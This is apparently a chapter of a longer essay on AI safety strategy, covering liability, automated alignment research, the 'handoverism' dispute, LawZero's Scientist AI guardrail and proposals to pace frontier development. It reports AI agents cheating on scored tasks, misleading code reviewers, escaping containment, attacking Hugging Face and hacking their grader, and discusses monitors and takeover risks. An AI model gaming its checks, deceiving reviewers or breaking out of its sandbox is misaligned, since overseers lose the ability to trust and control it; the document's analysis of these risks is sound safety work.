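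Buterin found this kind of objection the most convincing criticism of his first essay. Critics in AI safety told him that his programme would make sense if there were fifty years to carry it out, but that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. In 2025 he responded by adding ways to slow dangerous development. He would first make people legally liable for the harm their AI systems cause, starting with users and then the companies that provide or develop the systems. He also suggests liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, which would give every hospital, laboratory and data centre a financial reason to secure its systems before an attack.

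Liability could speed up the adoption of protective technologies, which research alone cannot do, but Buterin concedes it would not restrain armies and others above the law. It also works poorly against a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to sue or pay. If stronger action were needed, he would support a temporary worldwide cut in the computing power available for AI, to give people time to prepare.

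## Using AI to speed up safety research

Protective technologies can limit the harm that advanced AI does, but they do not make the AI itself safer. Leading AI companies plan to let the loop of AI improving AI run, and they hope to have AI systems do enough safety research for safety to keep up with capability. Most of this research concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Dean Ball of OpenAI says that every leading company's safety strategy depends on increasingly capable AI to monitor other AI systems, improve security and help with alignment research.

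The plan addresses one of Ord's concerns, that the loop would accelerate capabilities more than safety research. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asks whether models that already help to build their successors could similarly speed up alignment research.

### OpenAI's superalignment programme

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on "superalignment", the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. They wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one and run many copies of it. OpenAI gave the project four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured as of that July.

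The team also worked on ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. *The Breaking Point* (2025), a blog post about the programme, lists several. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges. Iterated amplification splits a hard task into parts simple enough to check. Research on weak-to-strong generalisation examined whether a weak supervisor can bring out the full abilities of a stronger model.

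Leike resigned in May 2024 because he thought OpenAI was putting products before safety, according to Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike*. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month, less than a year into a planned four, which shows how easily a company can withdraw resources it has promised to safety. No model of that time could do alignment research by itself, so the programme ended before anyone could test its central idea. The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic* reports that Leike's new job included automated alignment research, so the idea continued at a competitor.

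### What AI does and what people still decide

A safety project has five steps: choosing a problem, generating ideas for solving it, running experiments, checking the results and applying what works to the next model. By 2026, AI systems could do much of the work between the first and last steps. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that reduces failures such as political bias with minimal human intervention. In April, Anthropic reported that its agents had outperformed human researchers at training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, one of the superalignment team's old problems.

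A more detailed test followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in an Anthropic fellowship programme, set agents powered by the company's Claude models to work on ten known failures. The paper version's narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, fits the results better. The table shows how AI and people divided the work.

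| Step | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a problem | nothing | chose the ten failures and the tests for each |
| Generate ideas | surveyed earlier research and proposed methods | set rules for what a method may use |
| Run experiments | wrote the code and trained the models | set the time and computing power for each attempt |
| Check results | reviewed code and looked for cheating | designed the scoring and kept one test hidden |
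| Apply to the next model | made training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 | limited what the AI could change and set the conditions for success |

The ten failures were all problems that researchers had already described and learned to measure.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | gives up a correct answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
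| Prompt injection | obeys instructions hidden in a document or other data |
| Power seeking | acts harmfully or secretly to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | makes claims that the source it was given does not support |
| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group shape its answers |
| Privacy violation | reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
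| Reward hacking | exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research, and five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, and trained a small open model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where the other agents could build on it. Agents could not use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and another copy of Claude read their code to enforce these rules.

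The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new result − old result) / (perfect result − old result)

For example, a model that goes from 40 to 85 per cent good behaviour closes 75 per cent of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests by taking their geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and none of it on the third would score 0, though an ordinary average would give it 53 per cent. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

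For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's results on the hidden test. The methods the researchers selected for further trials still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced bad behaviour in almost all the simulated conversations run by Petri, an auditing tool. But when agents worked with only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so the results depended on people choosing several good tests for each failure.

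Most of the agents' ideas were variations on known techniques. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on an earlier paper. When Chen and colleagues required more original methods, the winning one did much better in the Petri conversations on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Good variations are useful when a technique already exists, but they are weaker evidence that agents could solve a problem that has no promising approach yet.

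### The comparison with 28 researchers

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers. The researchers had all worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, 2.5 years on average, and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then carried out and scored the same way as the agents' methods.

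The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of them, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on the model's general abilities. For deception, Anthropic reports that agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while human researchers closed 20 per cent.

The team does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their ideas after seeing how they performed and the people could not. The winning method was also the best of roughly 150, so some of its lead was probably luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation moved their scores by about 2 points, the highest score would still be about 5 points above the true value. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading companies might have produced stronger ideas with more time and resources.

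The agents are still cheaper than people. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processors that train the models, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960. The team paid people $150 an hour, and a single human idea cost up to $1,200. The agents also did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction, although all of them had read the same human research. The study makes a good case for using agents to search through many possible fixes, but it does not show that they have better judgement than people about what to work on.

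### The checking bottleneck

A faster search speeds up the whole project only if people can keep up with the results. Suppose AI does 80 per cent of a safety project twenty times as fast, and people do the remaining 20 per cent, mostly checking, at the old speed. By the bottleneck formula, the speedup is

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/20) = 1 / 0.24 ≈ 4.2

A project that used to take 100 days now takes 24, of which AI takes 4 and people take 20. Human work has gone from a fifth of the project's time to five sixths.

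| Share of the work done by AI | Speedup if AI is 20 times as fast | Speedup if AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 5 |
| 95% | 10.3 | 20 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 100 |

The human part may also take longer. If AI's work is harder to follow than a colleague's and checking it takes 30 days instead of 20, the speedup drops to 2.9.

A 4.2-fold speedup in safety research is enough only if capability research does not speed up by more. Suppose a new generation of AI arrives every year and needs a year of safety work. If the loop then produces ten generations a year and safety research goes 4.2 times as fast, developers will finish the work for only about four of the ten. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, well below the tenfold speedup in this example, so the bottleneck does not yet rule the plan out.

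Research would go faster if AI also did the checking. This largely happened in the August study, where automated tests and monitors evaluated 1,601 methods, too many for people to review one by one. But people first had to choose the tests and make sure they worked, and they will have to keep replacing the tests as models improve and the old ones become too easy.

Slow experiments can be another bottleneck. An agent can try dozens of methods in 48 hours if each takes half an hour to train, but it could not finish a single experiment in that time if the failure being studied appears only after a model has worked on its own for three days. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. They suggest training models to predict which experiments are worth running. This could save time, though predictions about unfamiliar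 kinds of failure would need checking.

### Whether people can recognise good safety work

Some important safety problems lack good tests. There is no standard test yet for whether a system far more capable than people will remain safe after release, and there is no test at all for a failure that has never occurred.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, describes three ways the plan could fail. The AI system doing the research might sabotage it. People and AI might together fail to find a solution, but they would know they had failed. Or the research might look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI notice, so that developers wrongly believe the next model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on undetected errors because these could occur even if the automated researcher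 is not trying to deceive anyone. They argue that alignment research includes important tasks without clear right answers, many of which are hard to supervise.

Adding more AI checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three independent checkers each miss 20 per cent of serious errors, only 0.8 per cent of those errors get past all three. If the checkers were trained in the same way and share the same blind spots, the figure could stay close to 20 per cent. Debate and similar methods are meant to help because an opponent has a reason to point out a flaw that a neutral checker might overlook. But the opponent has to be able to see the flaw, and the judge has to understand the explanation.

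Defenders of the plan can reply that human safety research also contains undetected errors, and that recognising a good solution is often easier than finding one. Both points are true, but human researchers do not usually produce hundreds of results in two days, all shaped by the same training. According to Reed's summary of a June 2026 podcast interview, Irving thinks the companies' plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working as AI goes from human-level to superhuman.

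### Whether the automated researchers can be trusted

The August study found its agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases agents created training data that imitated the tests, and in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the methods that the study reported as its best came from cheating.

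That is a low rate and the checks worked, but Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The 2.4 per cent also includes only the cheating the monitors found. Automated safety research relies on groups of agents, which may behave worse than single ones. Anthropic found in separate research that groups of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents.

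The evidence on whether alignment is improving overall is mixed. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, writes that more capable models have also become better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training models on human feedback, is more pessimistic. In lectures presented in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. He cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents took over the computers running their own test. He thinks developers should probably slow down now.

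A common reply is that people could check a model of about human ability, use it to align a slightly better one, and continue in small steps, so nobody would have to trust a superhuman system at the start. Chen and colleagues tried one such step by giving Claude Sonnet 5 about 60 hours to correct the ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The corrected model scored 65 per cent on the Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples, while published methods for other models have used hundreds of thousands or more.

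This is encouraging, but the early version had already received some alignment-related training, and Sonnet 5 was improving its results on the same audit that produced the final score. The risk of failure also grows with the number of steps. If each step had a 95 per cent chance of passing on good alignment, and one failure spoiled all later steps, a chain of ten would succeed only about 60 per cent of the time. Developers can improve these odds by catching failures between steps, which again depends on good checking.

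Some critics argue that an AI system able to solve alignment would already be dangerous. The August study partly addresses this concern, because its agents did useful work without being able to run the whole project. The concern remains open for harder problems, where AI systems may become able to do the research and to deceive the people checking it at the same time.

### Whether the effort goes to safety

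Even trustworthy automated researchers would not help safety keep up if companies mostly used them to build more capable models. The same kind of system could do either job. If a company replaced the safety tests in the August study with programming tests, the agents would search for ways to make models better at programming. Ball notes that alignment research can also improve capability, since a model that follows instructions better is more useful.

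Companies have commercial reasons to fix some failures, because customers dislike models that invent facts or obey instructions hidden in an email. Customers are much less likely to notice a model that behaves well in every ordinary situation but would act against its developers if it had the chance, so companies have far less commercial reason to work on that problem.

A company could commit in advance to spend a fixed share of its computing power on safety, or to delay each new model until the safety work on it is finished. OpenAI made the first kind of commitment to its superalignment team, and no outsider could enforce it. Tying each release to safety results would be stronger because it slows capability whenever safety falls behind, but the plan would then rely partly on deliberate slowing, not just on automated research.

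### The dispute over "handoverism"

In late 2026, critics raised a political objection to the plan, that it ends with AI systems in charge. They call the view behind the plan "handoverism". In *Against Against Handover*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines handoverism as the belief that people should put their own interests first, but that aligned AI in positions of control may serve those interests well. He distinguishes it from successionism, which he rejects and defines as the belief that AI should replace people even at their expense.

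The dispute became widely known on 25 November, when the news site Axios reported on opinion inside Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, the report's unnamed sources said some employees associated with chief executive Dario Amodei believe humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Anthropic disputed this. Ball, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, calls handover a "silent consensus" and says the view is extremely common in AI safety circles, though not everyone who expects handover approves of it.

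Amodei replied at length the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI, and wrote that AI needs legitimate democratic government. He argued that people should not give up self-determination for efficiency, even if AI made better or faster decisions. Leike has also publicly rejected the supposed consensus. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta have also spoken out against handing control to AI, but Amodei replied that their companies sell much the same automation as Anthropic.

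He was less categorical about AI that does specific tasks. In the same statement, which NDTV Profit prints in full, he called AI an "incredibly valuable tool" for alignment research but warned that people may not be able to trust its work. He also repeated that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

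These statements answer the claim that Anthropic's leaders want AI to govern, but not the worry that people could lose control of AI development without deciding to. If AI does 99 per cent of a hundred-day project, people have one day's work left in which to judge it. They may still sign every approval while relying entirely on other AI systems' reports of the results. Competition makes this likely, because each check a company removes lets it move faster.

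Barak wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping well-aligned systems ahead of any that are not. He does not think the present path will achieve this. A better one would probably need a limit on the speed of progress, and he does not know how to set it. He admits that monitoring may not be enough if capability grows too fast.

Alexander questions whether human control is always safer. Today a would-be tyrant needs soldiers and workers, who might refuse to cooperate. If AI replaces them and obeys whoever is in command, a few officials could seize power permanently. He suggests making military AI loyal to democracy itself, and accepts that this would already be a form of handover. The danger is real, but his solution assumes that developers know how to make AI reliably loyal to anything. Automated safety research would have to achieve that first, and the people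 supervising it cannot yet assume that their AI researchers are loyal.

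## Building AI that does not act as an agent

Automated safety research relies on AI agents whose loyalty nobody can yet assume. Some researchers would rather get the benefits of advanced AI from systems with no goals of their own, so that loyalty matters less.

An agent here is a system that chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve a goal. Software that picks a route and drives the car there is an agent, while software that suggests three routes and lets the driver choose is a tool. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, says that agency depends on a system's affordances (the actions open to it), goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. LawZero wants to make AI more intelligent while limiting its affordances and goals.

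### Comprehensive AI Services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed replacing the single superintelligent agent with "Comprehensive AI Services". A service does a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a machine part. A superhuman translation service might know a great deal about the world and still only translate. With enough services, people could accomplish anything a general AI could, although no single system would do every task.

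Some of these services would develop other services. One might generate training data, for example, while another searches for better network designs and a third tests the results. AI technology would improve recursively without any system rewriting itself. Drexler considers this the most direct route to an intelligence explosion, and he sees no natural role in it for self-modifying agents. By the time such agents became easy to build, services would already do the work they might have been built to do.

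Drexler's proposal lets the AI research loop run, possibly very fast. It is meant to avoid a runaway agent by having people decide which services to build and by giving no service a reason to expand its own task. Drexler distinguishes between taking part in AI research, guiding it and monitoring it. He thinks people can guide and monitor from outside the central research loop, so oversight need not slow basic research. Services that act in the world raise different concerns.

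Speed remains a problem, because services that work faster than their human reviewers must either wait for review or proceed unchecked. The design might avoid creating an AI with plans of its own, but it does little to address Ord's worry that change will happen too fast for people to respond.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part generates theories to explain observations, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. These probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that about 70 per cent of the statements rated at 70 per cent turn out to be true. If two theories fit the data equally well but give an event chances of 90 and 20 per cent, the answer should be the average, 55 per cent.

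*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design in more detail. A "Predictor" takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. For hard questions, an "Explainer" generates intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof sketch, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is.

The training data is part of what would keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, and so learn to imitate people who want things. Bengio and colleagues would first rewrite most text as a record of who said what. The sentence "I must not be shut down" would become a statement that someone wrote those words, which would not train the Predictor to adopt the wish. The Predictor would judge separately whether a claim is true, by checking it against direct measurements, program outputs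 and mathematical proofs.

The other protection is "consequence-invariance", which means that training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Suppose a bank will survive if the Predictor announces that it is safe, but depositors will withdraw their money and make it fail if the Predictor announces that it will probably fail. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy alone cannot decide between them. In this design, separate software makes that choice using written criteria that people can audit.

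The same software, called the scaffold, also runs a guardrail. Before it releases an answer, it asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm is with and without the release. It withholds the answer if

ln(odds of harm if released / odds of harm if withheld) ≥ α

where the odds are p/(1 − p) for a probability p, and α is a threshold that the designers set. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. Suppose that answering would raise the chance of harm from 1 to 30 per cent. The odds rise 42-fold, the logarithm is about 3.7, and a threshold of 1 blocks the answer. The guardrail can also check what other AI systems propose to do, which is the first use LawZero has in mind.

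### How unlikely a dangerous Predictor is

Training might still produce a Predictor with a hidden goal by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than the designers allow. They prove that, at any point in training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous before training, among those that match the training target about equally well. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million.

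Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users by misjudging 100 replies to each. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000). But errors in a neural network often have a common cause. If 1 per cent of comparable Predictors wrongly treated emotional dependence on a chatbot as harmless, that one mistake could produce all 10,000 errors, and R would be 1 per cent. This doesn't refute their theorem, which they state does not assume independence, but it does mean that the figure of 10^(−20,000) should not reassure anyone.

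They expect C to be small because nothing in training points towards harm. Neither C nor R can be calculated in practice, and tests could show that R is too large but not confirm that it is small. The proof is short algebra, so the conclusion is only as strong as the informal case for these two numbers. The proof also covers only hidden goals in a single Predictor, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that someone builds around the Predictor.

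### What LawZero has built and tested

LawZero's published work is still mostly theoretical. The 2026 safety case lists what rewriting the training data must achieve but does not give a finished method, and it leaves experimental validation to future work.

One experiment on LawZero's research page used existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by masking part of the activity or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence was affected. All the models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Since developers sometimes use such masking during training, a model might learn to detect that it is in training and could then behave differently after release. The experiment is useful evidence about this problem, but it does not test the proposed solution.

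LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, the Canadian and German governments are providing 300 million Canadian dollars, which will help pay for researchers and dedicated computing infrastructure. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional book excerpt from November 2026, says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

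Bengio has also changed his priorities because AI is advancing faster than he expected. He says in CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* that LawZero now aims for results that could matter sooner, in particular an alternative to training methods that almost inevitably teach AI to cheat. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes the immediate goal as a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models.

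### One research task done in three ways

Suppose a company wants a training method that produces an equally good model with half the computing power. The table shows who would decide at each step if the company used a single agent, a set of services or a Scientist AI.

| Step | Single agent | Services | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | people | people | people |
| Propose methods | the agent | a design service | people, with suggestions from the AI |
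| Choose what to test | the agent | people, from the service's list | people, using the Predictor's probabilities |
| Run the tests | the agent | a testing service with a fixed budget | people or ordinary software |
| Judge the results | the agent | people, with a report from a separate checking service | people, after asking what the results imply |
| Train the next model | the agent, unless someone stops it | people | people, after a risk estimate |

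The agent might discover that altering the test is easier than improving the method, or that more computers would help it do better. A design service that sees only past results cannot alter the test or acquire computers, but people have to make decisions at several steps. With a Scientist AI, they would ask how likely a model trained by method B is to match the current one, and how likely the new model is to hide mistakes from its testers.

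Answers like these could speed up research. If 5 per cent of the proposed methods work, people who test them at random need 20 attempts on average to find one. If half of the Predictor's top-ranked methods work, people who start with those need two on average. A system with no goals could therefore make this part of the loop ten times as fast, and competitors could use the result to build agents.

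### Whether goals emerge anyway

Drexler and Bengio differ over reinforcement learning, in which developers strengthen behaviour that scores well. Drexler thinks it can produce useful services without producing agents that seek reward, though he accepts that the resulting systems could be dangerous. Bengio writes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) that systems trained this way keep behaving as if rewards were still coming. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so a capable system may pursue them without being asked.

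Recent events favour Bengio, who points to incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. Evidently, an agent given a narrow task will not necessarily keep to it. Agents in these incidents also coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, whereas Drexler had argued that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. He may still be right about services that share little information, since the incidents involved agents trained to act.

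Scientist AI avoids that kind of training, but its network could still contain something like a goal that the Explainer cannot describe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the argument that harmful patterns of error are rare. Their rules also forbid developers to choose between saved versions of a Predictor based on how well each did after release. A company selling the product would find this rule hard to follow, because customers keep the versions they like and drop the others, which also selects versions by their consequences.

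A system can also acquire goals when people combine parts that have none. A short script could list a thousand possible actions, use the Predictor to find the one most likely to raise a company's profits, carry it out and repeat. The combined system would be an agent, even if the Predictor's answers were always truthful. If disabling an inspection were the listed action most likely to raise profits, an accurate Predictor would rank it first and the script would carry it out. Drexler's services could be chained together in a similar way, and he writes that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need further study.

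Bengio and colleagues agree that people can build agents around their Predictor, but reply that the goal would then be written in code that people can read and the guardrail would check every step. An explicit goal is easier to inspect than a hidden one, but small risks can accumulate even when every step is checked. If the threshold is 0.1 and each action adds 0.05 to the logarithm of the odds of harm, every action passes. A hundred of them could add 5, multiplying the odds by 148 and raising a risk of 0.01 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. The safety case suggests a limit on total risk as one remedy but leaves the details open.

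### Whether tools can compete with agents

Gwern made a well-known case against tool AI in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. His economic argument is that a tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it, so an agent will be faster, cheaper and more useful. He also argues that agents will become more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing power learns more than one that passively receives data. People who own a good tool will therefore keep turning it into an agent.

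The market has largely developed as he expected. By early 2025, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the leading companies were increasingly focused on agents that could plan and act across almost all human tasks. In 2026 Bengio said that training models to use software and interact with people was a normal stage of development. Companies now use agents to write code and run safety experiments, tasks on which earlier chatbots could only give advice.

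*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) illustrates how much human approval can reduce the speed advantage of a more intelligent AI. In its simulation of a search for discoveries in a purely digital field, a highly intelligent system finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps needed slow authorisation. Luuk regards this as a safety benefit, but a company that had paid for the more intelligent system would have a strong reason to remove the approvals.

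Drexler replies that customers pay for services, and that a general agent offers nothing compelling that a set of services cannot. He also sees little competitive pressure to hand over strategic decisions, and thinks human oversight adds value to design work. This is convincing for a decision such as where to build a factory, which a company makes rarely and can take weeks over. It is much less convincing for the thousands of small choices in AI research, where waiting for people slows the work most.

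LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that its approach involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is true, an accurate system that cannot act may lose customers to a less honest one that can. LawZero's current research includes agentic extensions, which suggests that it also sees demand for systems that can act.

Selling the Predictor as a guardrail avoids much of this competition, because companies could keep their agents. But in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says the guardrail must be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors. So LawZero would have to keep up with the leading developers, or persuade them to train a Scientist AI on the same scale as their own models. These developers would also have to accept blocked actions and delays, either voluntarily or because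 a law required it. And a company could still use research agents monitored by the guardrail to build its next model, so the loop would continue as long as the Predictor classified each step as safe.

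## Slowing the loop by agreement or enforcement

LawZero's guardrail would work only if developers accepted the delays it causes. Some people want to deliberately slow frontier AI development, or even pause it, which they call pacing. According to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement*, the biggest question in the debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI.

### What a limit would apply to

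A government could limit the use of AI in AI research, the computing power available for it, how much capability grows each month, or the generation time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord lists five possible restrictions: careful monitoring, meaningful human control, monthly speed limits on capability, enforced pauses at certain capability levels, and bans on certain ways of using AI to improve AI. He does not work out how to enforce them. The table gives a possible measure for each and adds a cap on computing power.

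| Restriction | Possible measure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | generation times that developers report | developers supply the figures |
| Human control | share of research decisions that people make, and the time they spend on each | people can approve work they do not understand |
| Monthly limit on capability | change in the score on a fixed set of tests | the result depends on the scale |
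| Pause at a set capability level | pass or fail on tests for a dangerous skill | a model may do worse on a test than it could |
| Ban on one approach | computer logs of which models worked on which project | inspectors need access inside the company |
| Cap on computing power | number of chips and hours of use | better software gets more out of the same chips |

A monthly limit on capability gains would be hard to write, though it sounds the most direct, because its effect depends on how capability is measured. Ord compares two measures of reliability, the percentage of correct answers and the average time between mistakes. If a model improves from 99 to 99.9 per cent correct, its accuracy rises by less than 1 per cent, but it completes 1,000 tasks per mistake instead of 100. A rule that allowed a 10 per cent gain per month would permit this improvement at once if it measured accuracy, but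 only after just over two years if it measured time between mistakes.

Computing power is relatively easy to count because chips are physical objects. But a fixed cap on it restricts developers less as software improves. If software efficiency doubled every year, developers could do eight times as much with the same chips after three years. Eth and Davidson think the loop could accelerate through software improvements alone.

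Ord wants developers to report generation time, which has a simple unit, especially for pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data) and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. Developers would first need to agree on what counts as a new generation. Otherwise a company could make many small updates and call none of them a new model.

### From an option to a demand

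Calls to pause AI development go back to at least 2023. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. In 2026 the leading companies began to ask for something similar.

On 4 June Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Its *When AI builds itself* warned that full recursive self-improvement, though not inevitable, might come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reports that the company loosely modelled its proposal on agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading developers would have to take part, and each would need a credible way to show that it had slowed down.

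Anthropic did not explain how this would work. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Stokel-Walker that he did not think the call was genuine and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public only days earlier, which gave sceptics another reason to doubt it. The legislative framework in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* was more specific about disclosure than about the pace of development. It would require frontier developers to publish regular risk reports and hire at least one independent evaluator to review them.

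In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thezvi thinks that not asking for a slowdown helped the letter attract 1,224 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

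In an early count based on LinkedIn employee numbers, the letter's signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Senior researchers were well represented. Nate Soares of MIRI welcomed the admission that society might need more time, but called the letter too soft. He objected that security measures and oversight would be useless against a superintelligence that was already improving itself.

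Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its next generation. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

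He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
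3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend it on alignment. He thinks there was no good use for extra time in 2023, when studying the alignment of weak models was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can now learn from studying them.

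Two months later, in November, Paul Christiano went further and called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. thezvi reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also wants an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. One of the group's forecasters, Eli Lifland, had moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027 because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. thezvi agrees that people need more time, but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 below 50 per cent and warns against treating a 2027 arrival as the baseline.

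Christiano's pause would end when a safety condition is met, so it could last for years. Amodei rejects a full stop. In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He did propose a law with five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out:

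- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess risks before they start training a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
- **Testing and audits.** Government bodies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the authorities can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The law makes the first step of the September plan compulsory.
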